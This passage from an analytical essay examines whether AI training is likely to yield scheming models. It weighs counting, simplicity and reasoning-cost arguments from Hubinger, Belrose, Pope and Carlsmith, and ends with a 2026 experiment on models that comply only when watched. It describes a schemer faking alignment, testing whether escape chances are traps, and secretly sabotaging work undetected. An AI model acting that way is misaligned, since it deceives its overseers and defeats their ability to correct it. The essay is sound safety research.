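Even when a system contains an explicit objective, that objective may not describe what the system does. In one of their examples, a hospital's software asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the software would exploit flaws in the classifier rather than plot against lawyers. For example, it might pick a plan in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

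Carlsmith replied that goals can also explain behavior in a stronger sense. A person who books a flight because they want to be in New York represents both that goal and how the flight serves it. A model that planned this way could scheme even if it had no separate slot for goals.

If we define acquired goals by behavior, as in the coin game, counting goals means sorting policies into groups and counting the groups. "Wants paperclips" and "wants staples" might be two groups or one, depending on which situations we consider. We also can't infer from the number of groups how many weight settings each contains. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives a further reason to doubt the first premise. A model could earn maximum reward with a patchwork of motives, each active only in some contexts. Each motive would have to match the reward only in its own contexts,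 which allows many more combinations, so schemers may not be the only numerous class.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who developed the case for deceptive alignment, replied that Belrose and Pope were wrong to count each function once. He would count the algorithms that compute each function, weighted by the inductive bias of training. Simple functions have a large advantage under that count.

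Suppose every program is 30 bits long, and any bits a program doesn't use can have any value. If a general rule for addition needs 10 bits, the other 20 are free, so 2²⁰, or about a million, programs compute it. A program that memorizes the examples and gives arbitrary answers elsewhere might need 25 bits, which leaves 32 versions. Ten thousand different memorizers would then account for 320,000 programs, less than a third as many as the general rule. A hundred thousand would account for 3.2 million, about three times as many as the rule. So counting can predict generalization, but only if we know how much of the program each solution uses.

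Counting schemers this way removes much of the apparent advantage of having many goals. Specifying one goal out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so each goal gets 1/1,024 of the programs, and all 1,024 goals together get the same share as a program with an unspecified goal would. A schemer thus saves the bits that would specify the intended goal but needs extra bits for any machinery that scheming requires. A later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay also makes the point about saved bits, calling counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. In reply, another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights.

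Belrose questioned whether "algorithm" has a clear enough meaning here. It is not obvious that a network runs one definite algorithm, distinct from both its weights and the function it computes. Gradient descent also doesn't choose among programs of different lengths, because the network's size and number of operations are fixed in advance.

Hubinger answered that program length was only a convenient illustration, and that counting actual weight settings would be better, but researchers do not understand them well enough to do it. Belrose agreed that one could measure solutions by their probability under the distribution used to initialize the weights, but did not consider that a counting argument, because it does not assume indifference. Under that measure, the claim that more weight settings produce scheming models than not is empirical, and nobody has tested it.

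### A schemer would pass the held-out test

In his reply, Carlsmith accepted that hazy counting would have led people to expect overfitting, but questioned how much follows from that failed prediction. Suppose Bob went golfing last week in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. This shows that Bob likes golf, but it hardly helps us predict which restaurant he will choose.

The failure of the counting argument for overfitting would be better evidence against the one for scheming if schemers resembled overfitted networks in a way that mattered to SGD. But an overfitted network does badly on new examples from the same source as the training data, while a schemer does well on them because it has a reason to do well whenever it might be under test. The evidence that SGD avoids overfitting comes from tests on such examples, which a schemer would pass.

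Goal misgeneralization may be a closer comparison. One commenter on the essay pointed to CoinRun, where including a few training levels with the coin in a different place made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin. Countless strange rules also fit those levels, but the agent didn't learn any of them. Another commenter had already replied that such agents could not scheme. If an agent can scheme, every long-term goal is compatible with every training level, so adding levels doesn't rule out any of those goals. This reply assumes that the agent already plans deceptively, so it doesn't show that training would produce such an agent.

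### Are schemers simpler?

Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* treats two cases separately because he thought researchers understood inductive biases too poorly for a single analysis. In the first case, the final model depends heavily on the path training takes, and in the second it does not. The simplicity argument belongs to the second case. In Carlsmith's summary, a model's complexity is roughly the sum of the complexities of its world knowledge, its planning procedure and its goal. If only the goal differs between models, a schemer can have whichever long-term goal is simplest, while a model with the intended goal needs something like "follow instructions helpfully and honestly".

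Carlsmith estimates that the saving is small. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each of these concepts then takes about a million weights on average, a millionth of the total. A schemer could not save even that much, because it needs to understand honesty to fake it. It could save only on the "pointer" that turns a concept into a goal. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer needs about 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is at most a twenty-billionth of the model.

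Whether a 50-bit difference in simplicity is negligible depends on why SGD would favor simplicity. If simple goals help only by freeing weights for other uses, 50 weights in a trillion hardly matter. If instead each extra bit halves a solution's probability, as in the count of programs, being 50 bits simpler multiplies the odds by about 10¹⁵. But 50 bits is only about six characters of ordinary text, and the machinery for scheming could easily take more than that to specify. A model that already plans well for other purposes might need little extra machinery. No one has measured how much simpler a schemer's goal would be or how many bits the extra machinery would add.

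The argument also implies that if SGD favored simple goals strongly enough, and the path of training did not matter, it should produce a model with the simplest long-term goal of all, even if training was entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith suggests "maximize hydrogen" as an example of such a goal, but doubts this would happen. If goals that were prominent in training are easier to adopt, that also favors the intended goal and reward itself. A schemer would also have less reason to scheme if SGD kept replacing its goal with a simpler one, because good performance would not protect its current goal.

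In another parody, Belrose and Pope argue that a preference for simplicity should produce overfitting too, because an overfitted network could output the same constant on every new input, which is simpler than adding correctly. This parody is weaker than their first because, as Carlsmith replied, fitting the training data and outputting a constant everywhere else does not look simple as a whole.

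### The cost of extra reasoning

A scheming model has to do reasoning that other models can skip, and Carlsmith describes three kinds. The model has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to check whether an apparent chance to escape human control is real or a trap set by its developers. If it secretly sabotages their work in the meantime, it also has to avoid getting caught. This last kind of reasoning is optional but probably the most demanding.

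For a rough comparison, Carlsmith imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If a schemer needs ten of them to decide to do well in training, that reasoning uses 0.1% of the computation. Representing the more complicated goal would take at most about 0.0001% of the weights, so Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning counts against scheming more than the simpler goal counts in its favor.

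These percentages measure different resources, and a thousandfold difference between them does not directly imply that SGD favors one solution. Carlsmith lists ways the extra reasoning could be less of a burden. The model could do it in parallel with its task, or remember its conclusion instead of deriving it again for each input. Developers could also increase the burden, for example by giving the model less time or making it plan in writing that people can read.

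The free energy formula puts simplicity and reward on the same scale, at least for an ideal Bayesian learner. Suppose a schemer needs 50 fewer weights, each of which would have added ½ to the LLC, but its extra reasoning lowers its reward by 0.001. The formula's main terms favor the schemer up to about 317,000 trajectories and the non-schemer after that. If the extra reasoning doesn't lower reward at all, the schemer's advantage keeps growing. The most important unknown is therefore whether scheming lowers reward very slightly or not at all.

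Belrose and Pope mention two inductive biases that might also work against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behavior completely in response to subtle signs that it is safe to do so. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning harder to learn. Both suggestions are reasonable, but language models often change their answer completely because of one word in a prompt, and they already follow long chains of reasoning when they write them out.

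### What rare solutions do to both sides

In the binary perceptron, successful algorithms find exponentially rare solutions, so the solution that training finds may not be like most solutions. Even a proof that most high-reward weight settings produce scheming models would not show whether SGD finds one of those settings.

The same example shows that even if schemers were rare among high-reward solutions, training might still produce one. Suppose schemers occupied only a millionth of the volume of those solutions. The solutions that algorithms find in the perceptron are far rarer than that, so SGD could still find schemers if they lay in a part of weight space that it reaches easily. The perceptron contains nothing like a schemer, so it provides no evidence about whether they would lie there.

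Participants in the debate also switch between count, volume and reachability. The strict argument relies on the number of possible goals. Hubinger's reply instead uses a weighted count of algorithms, which is closer to a volume. The experiments comparing random sampling with SGD suggest that volume is also an imperfect guide to which solutions SGD finds, especially when few examples separate the alternatives. A schemer that behaved perfectly in training would be an extreme case, because no training example would separate it from an honest model.

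Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that developers start their search from what they already have. The essay criticizes the broader claim that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, which it compares to creationist calculations about proteins. A protein that detects green light is extremely improbable as a random string, but evolution only had to slightly change a protein that detects red light, since the two are about 96% identical. New models likewise start from older ones and from human writing. This is a good reason not to treat the outcome of training as a random draw, though emergent misalignment shows that a solution close to the starting model can still be bad.

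### What each side would have to measure

To conclude that training probably yields a schemer, researchers would need to know what share of training runs produce one, across the initial weights and random choices that developers actually use. The volume of schemers among high-reward solutions could partly substitute for this share, but only with evidence that SGD reaches these solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose's proposal to measure the volume of initial weights that lead to a behavior comes closest to what is needed. It requires researchers to recognize the behavior, which is by definition difficult with schemers, so the first measurements would have to use small models in which the cue for misbehaving is known.

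Skeptics need to identify a property that SGD demonstrably favors and that non-schemers have but schemers lack. Higher reward might be such a property, though good performance on held-out data is not. Researchers could estimate how much reward a model loses through the extra reasoning that scheming involves by training matched models with and without that reasoning and comparing their rewards at equal computation. They could test whether SGD favors smooth functions by training networks on tasks where a policy that switches on a rare cue and one that never switches earn exactly the same reward, then counting how often each appears across many random seeds.

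An October 2026 experiment with a large language model comes close to that design. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for following a rule, but only in episodes where it was under observation, so "comply always" and "comply only when watched" earned the same reward. The traits they had given the model beforehand largely determined which of these policies training strengthened, even though the number of possible goals was the same in each case.
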